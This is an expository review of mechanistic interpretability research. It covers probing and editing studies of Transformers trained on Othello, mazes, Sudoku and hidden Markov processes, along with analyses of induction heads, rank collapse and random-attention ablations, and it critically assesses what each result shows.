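Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether tracing shows where an edit will work best. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of an edit to that layer. The two were almost unrelated, and edits often succeeded in layers that tracing did not identify as storing the fact. They also tried several other versions of the editing problem, including erasing a fact. In one version, tracing results were somewhat related to edit success, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

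The residual stream helps explain this result. Restoring an activation tests whether information passing through that point is enough to bring back the answer. An edit can succeed by making any suitable layer add a vector that outweighs the old answer, wherever the old answer came from, so a successful edit is poor evidence that the layer originally stored the fact. The result undermines the use of tracing as a guide to editing, though it doesn't refute tracing as a description of how information flows. The evidence also doesn't establish that the traced layer is where the fact is stored.

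### Checks before claiming that a model uses a property

Any claim that the model uses the information needs a comparison with random directions, matched for the number of directions and the size of the change. Matching the number alone may not be enough, because removing one random direction from a vector of 768 numbers removes on average only 1/768 of its squared length, while removing a direction found by a probe may remove far more. A stricter control uses directions for unrelated properties, chosen so that the activations vary just as much along them. If the researcher has trained a mapping, the same procedure should also fail on an untrained network.

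Measuring what else changes is just as important. If a patch makes the model treat Marseille as a Norwegian city, its answers about the city's country should change, and perhaps those about currency and language, but not its answer about whether the city has a port. Predictions on unrelated text should also stay nearly the same. The rules of a board game determine which outputs should change, but for a city the researcher has to decide in advance, since almost any result can be made to look reasonable afterwards.

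The size of an effect often matters more than whether it exists. Accuracy can hide a large change: if the probability of the right word falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the model's top answer stays the same. Elazar and colleagues therefore also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares all the probabilities before (p) and after (q) the change:

D = Σ p ln(p/q)

With only two possible words, the fall from 0.9 to 0.6 gives a KL divergence of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. Removing the information about phrase boundaries gave a divergence of 0.01, the same as removing random directions. This supports the paper's conclusion better than the unchanged accuracy does alone.

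Finally, different methods should agree. If later layers use the country encoded at "Marseille", removing it should make answers about the country less accurate, patching in Oslo's value should produce "Norway", and a moderate shift towards the Norwegian average should make "Norway" more likely. These results should also hold for cities that weren't used to find the direction. If patching works but removal doesn't reduce accuracy, as with the carried one, the researcher should look for copies of the information and for accidental pathways before claiming the model uses it.

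## Tests on games, mazes and random processes whose true state is known

The rules of a board game determine the true state of the board after every move and which outputs should change when researchers edit a model's internal representations. Researchers have therefore trained small Transformers on games, mazes and artificial random processes, where they can check exactly what a probe decodes and what an edit does.

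### Othello from move lists alone

In Othello, one player has black discs and the other has white. A move is legal only if the new disc traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are occupied, but each disc's colour also depends on the moves made after it was placed.

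In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) wrote each Othello game as a list of the squares played, with one token for each of the 60 squares that players can fill (the four in the centre start out occupied). They trained an eight-layer Transformer, with activations of 512 numbers, to predict the next move. The training data contained no board, colours or rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 games by championship players.

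The top prediction of the version trained on random games was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network and 5.17% for the version trained on championship games. The researchers tested whether the model had memorised games by removing from the training data every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. The error rate on games the model had never seen was only 0.02%.

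They then trained probes to predict whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" would be wrong for 47% of squares. Linear probes were wrong for at least 20.4%, not much better than their 26.7% on an untrained network. MLP probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of only 1.7% at the seventh layer, compared with at least 25.4% on the untrained network. This is good evidence that the MLP probes were not computing the board state themselves.

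To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues chose a square and changed the colour of its disc in the activations. They kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x in small steps,

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

where L is the probe's loss on the edited board and α is the step size. One edit was not enough, because the next layer tended to restore the original disc. They therefore repeated the edit in five successive layers, always at the token for the latest move.

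If the edited board allows N moves, the model's N most probable moves should be exactly those. Suppose the legal moves are C3, D6 and F5, and the model's top three are C3, D6 and E2. The model has made two errors, missing F5 and including the illegal E2. Editing reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12 across 1,000 boards that can arise in a real game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach. Each missed move is matched by an illegal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means the model got the complete list right for at least 94% of the boards in the first set.

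These results are hard to attribute to an overly flexible probe. The researchers trained the probe only to recognise boards and didn't show it which moves should follow from an edit. The model had never encountered the unreachable boards, so it must have used something like the encoded board to produce legal moves for them.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same model and found that this conclusion resulted from the labels Li and colleagues had used. Nanda and colleagues' probes instead predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer in each study.

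| Labels | Probe | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Black, white, empty | MLP | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | not tested | 0.4% |

A small example shows how changing the labels can determine whether a linear probe works. Suppose an activation has two relevant entries. The first is 1 if the disc on some square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if black moves next and −1 if white does. The disc is black when the product of the two entries is 1, so black discs have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). If all four are equally common, both colours have the average activation (0, 0), so no linear classifier can fully separate them, but an MLP probe can compute the product.

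This would also explain the linear probes' error rates. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of each disc would be right on 53% + 47%/2 = 76.5% of squares, an error rate of 23.5%. The two studies found error rates of 20.4% and 25.0%.

With the right labels, much simpler edits worked. Nanda and colleagues added one vector per layer, such as the probe's "mine" direction for a square, instead of adjusting the activation step by step.

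| Edit by adding or subtracting a vector | Average errors without edit | Average errors with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo a change of colour from the latest move | 1.69 | 0.49 |
| Edit after move 30 only | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Some attention heads also matched the new labels, attending either only to the current player's past moves or only to the opponent's. Heads in the first layer write information about which squares have been played. A probe could tell empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy before these heads and 98.9% after them.

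The rules are the same for both players, so a model that predicts legal moves for whoever is next must track which discs belong to that player and which to the opponent. The failed linear probe had instead labelled discs as black or white, as someone looking at the board would, and its failure was weak evidence about other labellings. Nanda and colleagues compare this to a network that computes gravity and stores the square of a distance. Whether a researcher finds a linear representation in that network depends on whether they probe for the distance or its square.

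When a linear probe fails and an MLP probe succeeds, as happened here, it is worth checking whether another variable changes the meaning of the labels. A researcher could fit separate linear probes to positions with black to move and positions with white to move. For this model, both should succeed even with the original labels, because within each group a disc's colour determines whether it belongs to the player about to move.

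### One board or many local rules

These results don't establish that the model works out its moves from a single representation of the board. Othello's legality rule is local, so a few squares can be enough to show that a move is legal. For example, B4 is legal if it is empty, C4 holds an opponent's disc and D4 holds one of the player's own, whatever the rest of the board looks like. The model may therefore contain many rules like this one, including shortcuts that work without the full board.

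Nanda and colleagues found evidence of such shortcuts. At each layer, they used probes to check whether all 64 squares were decodable, and applied the model's final output matrix to check whether it already ranked the legal moves highest. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which should not happen if the model always worked out moves from a complete board. This became more common as the game went on. The pattern remained when they required only 90% of the squares, or only the squares needed to make the moves legal. Late in the game, few squares are empty and many of those are legal moves, so the model might do well by checking whether a square is empty and whether the squares around it have some simple property.

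Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained Othello models of several sizes. One with a single layer and a single attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Its activations encoded much of the board linearly, but editing this encoding did not change the model's moves in the expected way. The layer had apparently computed the board and the moves in parallel from the move list.

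In the one-layer model, only the output matrix follows the edited layer, so no later MLP layer could have used the edited board to work out new moves. This helps explain why the edits had no effect. Something similar may explain why edits to the last two layers of the eight-layer model also had no effect, although probes decoded the board there with 99.5% accuracy. Hazineh and colleagues found that edits worked best in the middle layers and early in the game, and suggest that late in the game the model may rely only on surface statistics.

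The edits after move 30 are the best evidence against that suggestion. They still lowered the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model continued to use the encoded board at a stage when shortcuts often gave the right moves sooner. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may contain several mechanisms that work in parallel, or that early layers may make a quick prediction that later layers refine using the board.

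The edits cannot show how the model computes the board. It has only eight layers, so it cannot replay 60 moves in sequence, and it may well determine each square's owner with many overlapping rules. Such a model could still have one shared board representation that later layers use. The demanding definition of a world model requires every answer to pass through an intermediate state. The late-game results are evidence that this model does not meet that definition, and so is its tendency to group boards by their legal moves when it learns new tasks. The evidence supports the weaker claim that the model encodes the board square by square and uses this information to choose its moves.

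### A retest with seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven types of model, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, each with and without earlier training on ordinary text. After training on the full set of random games, every version made an illegal prediction less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to generate two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on text often made the models worse at Othello. For example, after training on the full championship set, GPT-2 had an error rate of 13.6% with the earlier training and 5.6% without it.

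The study also compares the models' activations with each other. The researchers recorded two models' activations at the same points in the same games, fitted a linear mapping from one set to the other, and used cosine similarity to measure how closely the mapped vectors matched the other model's in direction. They also fitted mappings without specifying which activations were paired. The average similarities ranged from 69% to 97%, and the researchers take this as strong support for a shared model of the board.

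That conclusion seems too strong. The comparison used models trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games those models chose illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. Their activations could be similar because both had received the same moves or had reached the same stage of the game. The same comparison on untrained networks would show how much of the similarity comes from these factors. The retest greatly strengthens the evidence that many Transformers can learn to play legally, but it involved no edits, so it adds little evidence that they use a board to do it.

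Studies of chess models have produced similar results. Li and colleagues report that Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on chess games in 2021, and that its predicted moves suggested it kept track of the board. Later researchers examined the internals of chess models. Spies and colleagues cite Karvonen, who found structured representations of the board in one model, and Jenner and others, who found information about good future moves in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. Unlike the 2021 language model, Leela was trained to win.

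### Adding a passage to a maze

In the maze study by Spies and colleagues, the input lists a maze's connections in random order. Each connection names two neighbouring cells and ends with a semicolon. The input then gives a start and a target, and the model continues with the path between them. The researchers examined two six-layer models, Stan and Terry, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

In both models, attention heads in the first layer combine the names of the two cells at the semicolon that follows them. To see how the models encode the result, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They then used decision trees, which classify examples by a series of yes-or-no questions, to find the directions that signal a particular connection. In Terry, one direction was enough for each connection,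 while Stan used one direction specific to the connection and another that appeared for all connections.

This difference may explain why earlier attempts to change a model's path failed. *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* reported that models represent mazes linearly, and that these representations formed just as the models became much better at solving new mazes. But according to Spies and colleagues, editing along a probe's direction had not worked. They suspect that in models like Stan, a probe's direction mixes the specific signal with the general one, so an edit along it disturbs both.

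Editing the directions found by the autoencoders changed the model's path. To add a connection, the researchers set its direction to a high value at every semicolon, and the model often took a route through a passage that was missing from the text. To remove one, they set the direction to zero. They tried each edit on 200 examples per connection, and adding worked better than removing. Removing may have worked less well because the names of the two cells remain in the text, where other attention heads can still attend to them.

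Stan could not handle inputs longer than those it had trained on, because it learns a separate vector for each position in the text. The removal tests started from a maze with an extra connection written into the input, which made the text longer, so Stan failed all of them. Yet when the researchers instead added the connection's direction to Stan's activations, it used the extra connection in 35% of cases.

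These edits are good evidence that the models use the encoded connections to find a path. They are weaker evidence of a world model than the Othello edits are, because the input already lists every connection. The first layer only has to combine the two names in each connection, whereas an Othello model has to compute colours that no single token gives.

### A Sudoku model organised by rows, columns and boxes

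A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, and each digit from 1 to 9 must appear exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer on the steps of a program that solves these puzzles. A token stands for a placement, such as a 5 in row 1, column 1, and special tokens mark when the program makes a guess or abandons one. The model correctly filled every cell in 97.5% of new grids.

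Linear probes trained on the activations at the token that marks the end of the clues never exceeded 80% accuracy in predicting the digit in a particular cell. Other probes on the same activations predicted whether a particular digit was present in a particular row, column or box. There were 243 of these probes, one for each of the nine digits in each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes, and in the middle layers their accuracy was perfect.

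Probes for whether a digit was still possible in an empty cell were also perfect in these layers, and their directions show how the model builds this information. Two such probes for the same digit had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if their cells shared one unit and about 0.65 if they shared two. Without a shared unit it was close to zero. Suppose each probe's direction is the sum r + c + b of directions for the cell's row, column and box, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Two cells in the same row but in different columns and boxes then have the similarity

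(r + c + b)·(r + c′ + b′) / (√3 × √3) = 1/3

and two cells that also share a box have a similarity of 2/3. The measured values are almost exactly these.

This arrangement is useful because knowing whether a cell's row, column or box already has a 4 is enough to tell whether a 4 can go in that cell. It isn't enough to tell whether the cell already contains a 4, because three different 4s may occupy the row, column and box while the cell itself is empty. A probe that adds up information about units therefore cannot reliably determine a cell's content. The model may still be able to do so, because attention heads can retrieve the clues from the text.

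Kniazev and Fijalkow used patching to test whether the model relies on the directions for units. They took a grid where the model's top prediction was, for example, a 4 in a certain cell. They replaced the activation's values along the directions for a 4 in that cell's row, column and box with the values from the next step, after the 4 was in place. At the most sensitive layer, the score of the original prediction fell by about 25 points from an average of 16.8, and the top prediction changed in more than 99% of cases. About three quarters of the new top predictions were valid placements on the original grid.

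The results for the earliest layers weaken this evidence. The same procedure lowered the score there by 9 to 15 points and changed the top prediction in at least 95% of cases, although the researchers' probes indicate that this representation does not form until the fourth layer. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activation rather than from changing the encoded units. Patching along directions for a different digit, or for units that don't contain the cell, would help separate these two causes. The researchers acknowledge that this part of their evidence relies on a single patching method.

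The researchers tested some of the model's components more directly. Certain attention heads concentrate on one box or on a group of three rows or columns, and lower the scores of digits already there. When they replaced one head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements in its region rose by 0.94 to 1.69 points, while those in a comparable region fell slightly.

The last MLP layer contains 91 neurons that detect forced moves, two for each of ten Sudoku cells and one for each of the other 71. If a cell's row has a 1, 4 and 6, its column a 2, 3 and 5, and its box a 7 and 9, only 8 is left. A neuron for that cell then activates and raises the scores of all nine digits there by nearly the same amount, which favours the cell over the others. The earlier layers already rank the right digit first in 98.77% of such cases, so the neuron doesn't need to select the 8.

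The researchers tested this on 1,000 grids with two forced cells. For the cell that the model was about to fill, they set the corresponding neurons to their average activity. The score of the right placement there fell by 11.4 points and its probability by 0.59, while the score of the other forced placement rose by 0.66. Because the two cells were similar and only one placement was suppressed, this is strong evidence about what these neurons do. But the program that produced the training data always fills forced cells first, so the neurons may reflect that order as much as the structure of Sudoku. A model trained on other solving methods might not develop them.

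One result shows that accuracy scores can understate what a model represents. When the researchers applied the original probes later in the solving process, the share of exactly correct predictions fell towards zero. The representation remained, because the probes still gave higher scores to digits that were present than to digits that were absent. But the grid had filled up, and the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was now in the wrong place.

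### Hidden states and beliefs about them

In the games, the list of moves fully determines the state. Text often leaves the state uncertain, so a good predictor has to keep track of several possibilities. The standard mathematical model of this situation is a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states. At each step it produces a token and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. An observer who knows these probabilities but sees only the tokens can assign a probability to each hidden state. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

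Suppose a system has two hidden states, A and B. State A produces the token x with probability 0.9 and y with probability 0.1. State B produces x with probability 0.2 and y with probability 0.8. After each token, the system switches states with probability 0.2. An observer initially assigns probability 0.5 to each state and then receives an x.

1. Multiply each belief by the probability of x in that state: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for A and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for B.
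2. Divide by the total, 0.55. The belief becomes 0.82 for A and 0.18 for B.
3. Allow for a possible switch: 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 gives 0.69 for A, which leaves 0.31 for B.

The general rule for the new belief in state j is

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x|i) T(i→j) / Σᵢ b(i) P(x|i)

where b is the old belief, P(x|i) is the probability of the token in state i, and T(i→j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j.

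If the first token had been y, the belief in A would have been 0.27 instead of 0.69. After two tokens, the belief has four possible values: 0.75 for xx, 0.57 for yx, 0.33 for xy and 0.23 for yy. Every further token doubles the number of possible histories. With two hidden states, the beliefs lie on a line between certainty of A and certainty of B. With three, they lie in a triangle where each corner represents certainty of one state, and for some processes they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

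Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this to predict what a model's activations should look like before examining them. They chose a process with three hidden states and three tokens, whose belief states form a fractal, and trained a four-layer Transformer on the tokens it produced. They then fitted a linear regression from the 64 entries of the final layer's activations to the three probabilities in the correct belief state. The regression's outputs formed the fractal when plotted in the triangle, though with much less detail early in training. As a control, they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input. The regression then placed every activation at the centre of the triangle, so it could not have produced the fractal by itself.

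The theory predicts that a model's activations contain more than information about the next token. One example is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who has just started doesn't know which of the three comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the token after that could also be either. After seeing 0 and then 1, the observer knows that the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are again equally likely, but the token after that must be 0. A model that tracks the observer's beliefs should have different activations in these two situations, even though its best prediction for the next token is the same.

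The fractal experiment does not test whether the model distinguishes between beliefs that lead to the same next-token prediction. In the example with two states, the probability that x comes next is 0.2 + 0.7p, where p is the belief in A, so you can calculate the belief from that probability. The same kind of calculation works for the process with the fractal. The final layer has to produce the next-token probabilities, so the fractal could appear there even if the model distinguished only between different next-token predictions.

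Shai and colleagues mention further experiments that bear more directly on this. In those experiments, the final layer represented the beliefs poorly, but the researchers found them spread across earlier layers. They think this happens when different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. The model must distinguish the beliefs to predict later tokens, but it can drop the distinction just before it produces the output. If this explanation is right, these results support the theory better than the fractal does, and a researcher who probed only the final layer would miss the representation.

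Two parts of the theory have less support. The researchers did not test whether the model updates its beliefs from token to token as the formula requires, and they did not edit a belief to see whether the predictions changed accordingly.

### From small worlds to ordinary text

The Othello model shows that training on sequences alone can lead a Transformer to represent and use information that isn't explicit in any token. This refutes the claim that next-token prediction can only produce a list of surface correlations. It doesn't show that a language model represents the geography of France, because language models are trained under very different conditions.

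The model trained on twenty million randomly played games, which contain over a billion moves on the same 64 squares, and it had nothing else to learn. Random play also produced a huge variety of positions. For the championship games, which were fewer and less varied, the best MLP probe was wrong about 9.4% of squares, compared with 1.7% for the random games. Ordinary text is more like the championship games, because people write about only a small, selective part of what could happen. A language model must also divide its capacity among many subjects.

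Experiments on the small models also test a particular kind of knowledge, the current state of something described in the input. An Othello model learns the rules in training, but it works out the board from each list of moves. The closest equivalent in a language model is keeping track of who is in the room in a story. Knowing the location of Marseille is different because the prompt may contain only the city's name, so the location has to be stored in the model's parameters. Success at one kind of task gives only limited reason to expect success at the other.

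Shai and colleagues say that they don't know how their results on hidden Markov models carry over to large models. Any process that produces text can be described as having hidden states, but the experiments used a handful of states and tokens, and the theory concerns the best possible predictors. Language has far too many possible situations for a model to keep exact probabilities for all of them.

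The methods from these tests transfer to language models more easily than the findings do. Researchers can still try several ways of labelling a property, look at the middle layers as well as the last, and test edits on combinations that never occur in the training data. But without a rulebook like Othello's, they may not be able to tell whether a partial success reflects an error in the model's representation or in their own expectations.

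## Measuring what self-attention contributes

Self-attention may have contributed little to a representation that a probe or an intervention finds in a Transformer, because the activation also includes contributions from the initial token vectors and the MLP layers. To measure what one component contributes, researchers have to switch it off, freeze it or replace it. Switching it off in a trained model tests whether that model relies on it, while training a new model without it tests whether the remaining parts could have learned to perform the same function.

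### Tracing an induction head

Attention heads can complete a pattern of the form A B … A, where B is a good guess for the next token. For example, if each word in "Mrs Oduya waved and Mrs" is one token, two heads in different layers can together predict "Oduya".

1. In an early layer, one head at every token gives nearly all its weight to the token just before. At "Oduya", it adds the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
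2. In a later layer, another head computes a query from the final "Mrs". This query matches the key of any token that carries the information "the previous token was Mrs", and only "Oduya" does.
3. The value at "Oduya" identifies that word. The head adds it to the residual stream at the final "Mrs", which raises the score of "Oduya" as the next token.

If the matching position has a scaled score of 4 and the other four positions have 0, the softmax gives "Oduya" a weight of 54.6/58.6, or 0.93. Researchers call the later head an induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that these heads follow patterns in the current text rather than in the training data, so they can work on sequences unlike any in training. If the text had said "Mrs Blom", the same matrices would have produced "Blom".

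An MLP layer can't do this on its own. Before any attention, the vector at the final "Mrs" is the same whether the earlier name was Oduya or Blom, and so is the MLP layer's output there. At best, the layer could raise the probability of the surnames that most often follow "Mrs" in the training text.

Induction heads may also matter for in-context learning more broadly, which is a model's ability to pick up a new task or association from its prompt. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), the evidence comes partly from the heads and the ability occurring together, and partly from experiments that manipulate the heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set the output of every induction head to zero while models predicted synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance,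 and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect, so disabling that many heads doesn't by itself explain the drop. This is strong evidence that induction heads matter for in-context learning on such synthetic sequences, but weaker evidence that they matter for it in ordinary language.

Models have to learn these heads. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that in a simplified two-layer Transformer, the training time before an induction head emerged grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context would make training to that point take about four times as long.

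### Attention without the residual stream

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. Suppose two tokens have the values 0 and 10, and each layer replaces a token's value with an average that puts a weight of 0.7 on its own value and 0.3 on the other's. After one layer the values are 3 and 7, and after two they are 4.2 and 5.8, so the gap has shrunk from 10 to 1.6.

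Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that a stack of attention layers with nothing else can collapse much faster than this. As the vectors become more similar, so do their keys, which evens out the attention weights and speeds up the averaging. Let r₀ measure how far the initial vectors are from being identical, and r_L the same after L layers. Then

r_L ≤ C^((3^L − 1)/2) × r₀^(3^L), with C = 4βH/√d

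where H is the number of heads per layer, d is the length of a query and β is a limit on the size of the weights. With C = 1 and r₀ = 0.5, the bound is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. This is called rank collapse, because a matrix whose rows are all the same has rank 1. The proof guarantees it only for small enough weights and fairly similar initial vectors, but the researchers also observed it well outside those limits.

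Real Transformers avoid the collapse mainly because of the residual stream, which skip connections carry past each layer. When the researchers removed the skip connections from BERT and two related models, the token vectors quickly became nearly identical. MLP layers can also slow the collapse in theory, and did so in a small model trained for the purpose. The MLP layers in the three larger models didn't help, but without skip connections they received inputs unlike any they had been trained on.

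Dong and colleagues also split a trained network's output into contributions from separate routes, each of which passes through some heads and skips the other layers. With six layers of two heads each, there are 12 routes through a single head and 64 through six. On a task of memorising random binary labels, routes through one head predicted more than 80% of the labels correctly by themselves, while long routes did little better than guessing. They conclude that a Transformer behaves like a collection of shallow networks.

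That conclusion needs some care, because a route shows only which heads the information passes through, and the attention weights in those heads can depend on earlier layers. In the example with Mrs Oduya, the name passes through one head, but that head would have attended to other positions without the earlier head.

### Evidence that MLP layers store facts

Causal tracing pointed to the middle MLP layers as important for recalling facts. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) provide a different kind of evidence by training small Llama-type Transformers with some of the weights frozen at their random starting values.

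One version of the Transformer had frozen MLP layers. Another had frozen query and key matrices but trainable value matrices. In a third, called MixiT, a fixed random matrix replaced the attention weights, so information moved between positions in the same proportions for every input. The rest of each model was trained as usual.

All of them had to memorise 262,144 random pairs of a key and a value. There were 512 possible values, so each pair took log₂512 = 9 bits to store, and

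bits per parameter = 9 × 262,144 × accuracy ÷ number of trainable parameters

| Version | Accuracy | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 790,400 | 2.98 |
| Frozen MLP layers | 19% | 394,880 | 1.13 |
| Frozen queries and keys | 69% | 724,352 | 2.25 |
| Random attention | 67% | 724,736 | 2.18 |

Freezing the MLP layers did the most damage. It also removed half of the trainable parameters, but the remaining ones stored less each, so the loss of parameters isn't the whole explanation. Learned attention evidently helps as well. Freezing the queries and keys removed only 8% of the trainable parameters and lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. (The standard model got every pair right and might have stored more, so its 2.98 bits is a minimum.)

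The results support the common view that MLP layers store most of a model's knowledge, with some contribution from attention. They don't show that any particular fact is stored in particular neurons, and Dong and colleagues don't claim that they do. Random pairs are also much simpler than a fact like Marseille's location, which a model may need to use in many different ways.

### What survives when attention is random

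The same study tested which other abilities need learned attention. In the retrieval task, the model received up to 30 key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and had to produce its value. The k-hop task chains k such lookups. Starting from the final "a" in "adcada", the first hop finds the previous "a" and takes the "d" after it. The second hop finds the earlier "d" and takes the "c" after it, so the answer for two hops is "c".

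| Task | Standard | Frozen queries and keys | Random attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking balanced parentheses | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Positive or negative review | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Loss on Wikipedia text | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Loss on educational web text | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

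Lower is better in the last two rows. Freezing the MLP layers had almost no effect on the first two tasks, with scores of 100% and 99.89%.

A model with random, frozen query and key matrices can still retrieve information because its attention weights depend on the text, and training can change the vectors that the matrices receive. Suppose each vector is a single number, the query matrix multiplies by 0.5 and the key matrix multiplies by 1. Training can't change these factors, but it can produce an attention score of 4 by making the two vectors 2 and 4. When the researchers examined the model with frozen matrices on the retrieval task, they found an induction head, with one head attending to the previous token and another retrieving the answer.

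The model with frozen queries and keys therefore shows that a model can learn attention patterns without changing those two matrices. It is poor evidence that learned patterns are unnecessary. Dong and colleagues also describe its language modelling as competitive, which is fair for the web text. On Wikipedia text, however, the loss rose by 0.29, so the typical probability of the right token was about a quarter lower (assuming natural logarithms).

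Random attention is the better test because its pattern does not depend on the text at all. On retrieval, this version did no better than picking one of the listed values at random, which would be correct about 13% of the time. It handled addition perfectly, perhaps because the digits that belong together are always in the same positions. It also classified the sentiment of reviews slightly better than the standard model did, and a review's overall tone can be recovered from almost any mixture of its words. So when a probe decodes sentiment from a Transformer's activations, learned attention may not have contributed to the result.

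### Tasks with known Bayesian answers

Unlike retrieval, which has a single right answer, many predictions require the right degree of uncertainty. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) compares several types of network on tasks designed so that Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of every answer.

In the bijection task, each sequence uses a new random one-to-one mapping from 20 symbols to 20 symbols. The model sees some of the pairs and must predict the partner of a new symbol. After 4 pairs, 16 possible answers remain, all equally likely, so the correct uncertainty is log₂16 = 4 bits. After 12 pairs, it is log₂8 = 3 bits. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings, so a model can't succeed by memorising them.

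The main score is the average difference between the model's uncertainty and the correct value. A low score alone would not show that the model's probabilities are correct, because a model could spread its probability evenly over the wrong 16 symbols and still match a correct uncertainty of 4 bits. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the Transformer's probabilities with the correct ones and found a close match.

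The second task requires updating beliefs in a hidden Markov model with five hidden states, which is new for each sequence. The third task requires recalling 16 pairs and is much like the retrieval task above, but with 256 possible cues and 256 possible targets.

Besides a Transformer, an LSTM and an MLP network, the comparison included Mamba, a state-space model. Such a model doesn't look back at earlier tokens. It carries a memory of fixed size from token to token, which in simplified form follows

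hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where hₜ is the memory after token t, uₜ is what the token writes to it and aₜ is the share of the old memory that remains. If a token writes 8 and a is 0.5, the next two tokens reduce this to 4 and then 2, unless they write something themselves. In Mamba, a and u depend on the current token, so the model can learn to keep some information for a long time and clear the rest.

| Model | Bijection, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall of 16 pairs |
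|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

For comparison, a model that always gave each of the 20 symbols a probability of 1/20 would have an average bijection error of about 1.1 bits if no input was repeated. The three networks that can carry information from token to token all solved this task almost perfectly. The MLP's failure is hard to interpret because the paper describes the MLP in one place as receiving the whole preceding sequence and in another as processing each position separately.

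Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with three abilities: accumulating evidence, updating beliefs about something that changes, and retrieving stored items by content. They credit the Transformer with all three, Mamba with the first two, and the LSTM with only the first. They call the Transformer the minimal architecture with all three.

That goes further than the results support. Mamba recalled 97.8% of the pairs, compared with the LSTM's 0.5%, although it took 2.5 times as much training as the Transformer. Four types of network are also too few to establish that one is minimal. The models were tiny, with around 600,000 parameters for recall and 2.7 to 4.8 million for the other two tasks. The LSTM may not have failed for lack of memory, since 16 pairs amount to only 256 bits, which fit in eight 32-bit numbers.

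Training details can matter more than the choice of network. The paper reports that a second Transformer of almost the same size, tuned for the hidden Markov task, had an error of 0.000075 bits instead of 0.049. That is more than 600 times smaller, while the errors of Mamba and the Transformer in the table differ by a factor of two. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison shows what each design achieved under standard training, not the limits of what it can do.

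To test attention's role within the Transformer, they trained a version of the tuned model without attention in its top two layers. Its error was only 0.0016 bits at the training length of 20 steps, but rose to 1.79 bits at 50 steps, where the full model's error was 0.029. Attention in those layers was evidently important for applying the method to longer sequences. Probes for the correct uncertainty suggested that the MLP layers did most of the numerical updating, while attention supplied the relevant information.

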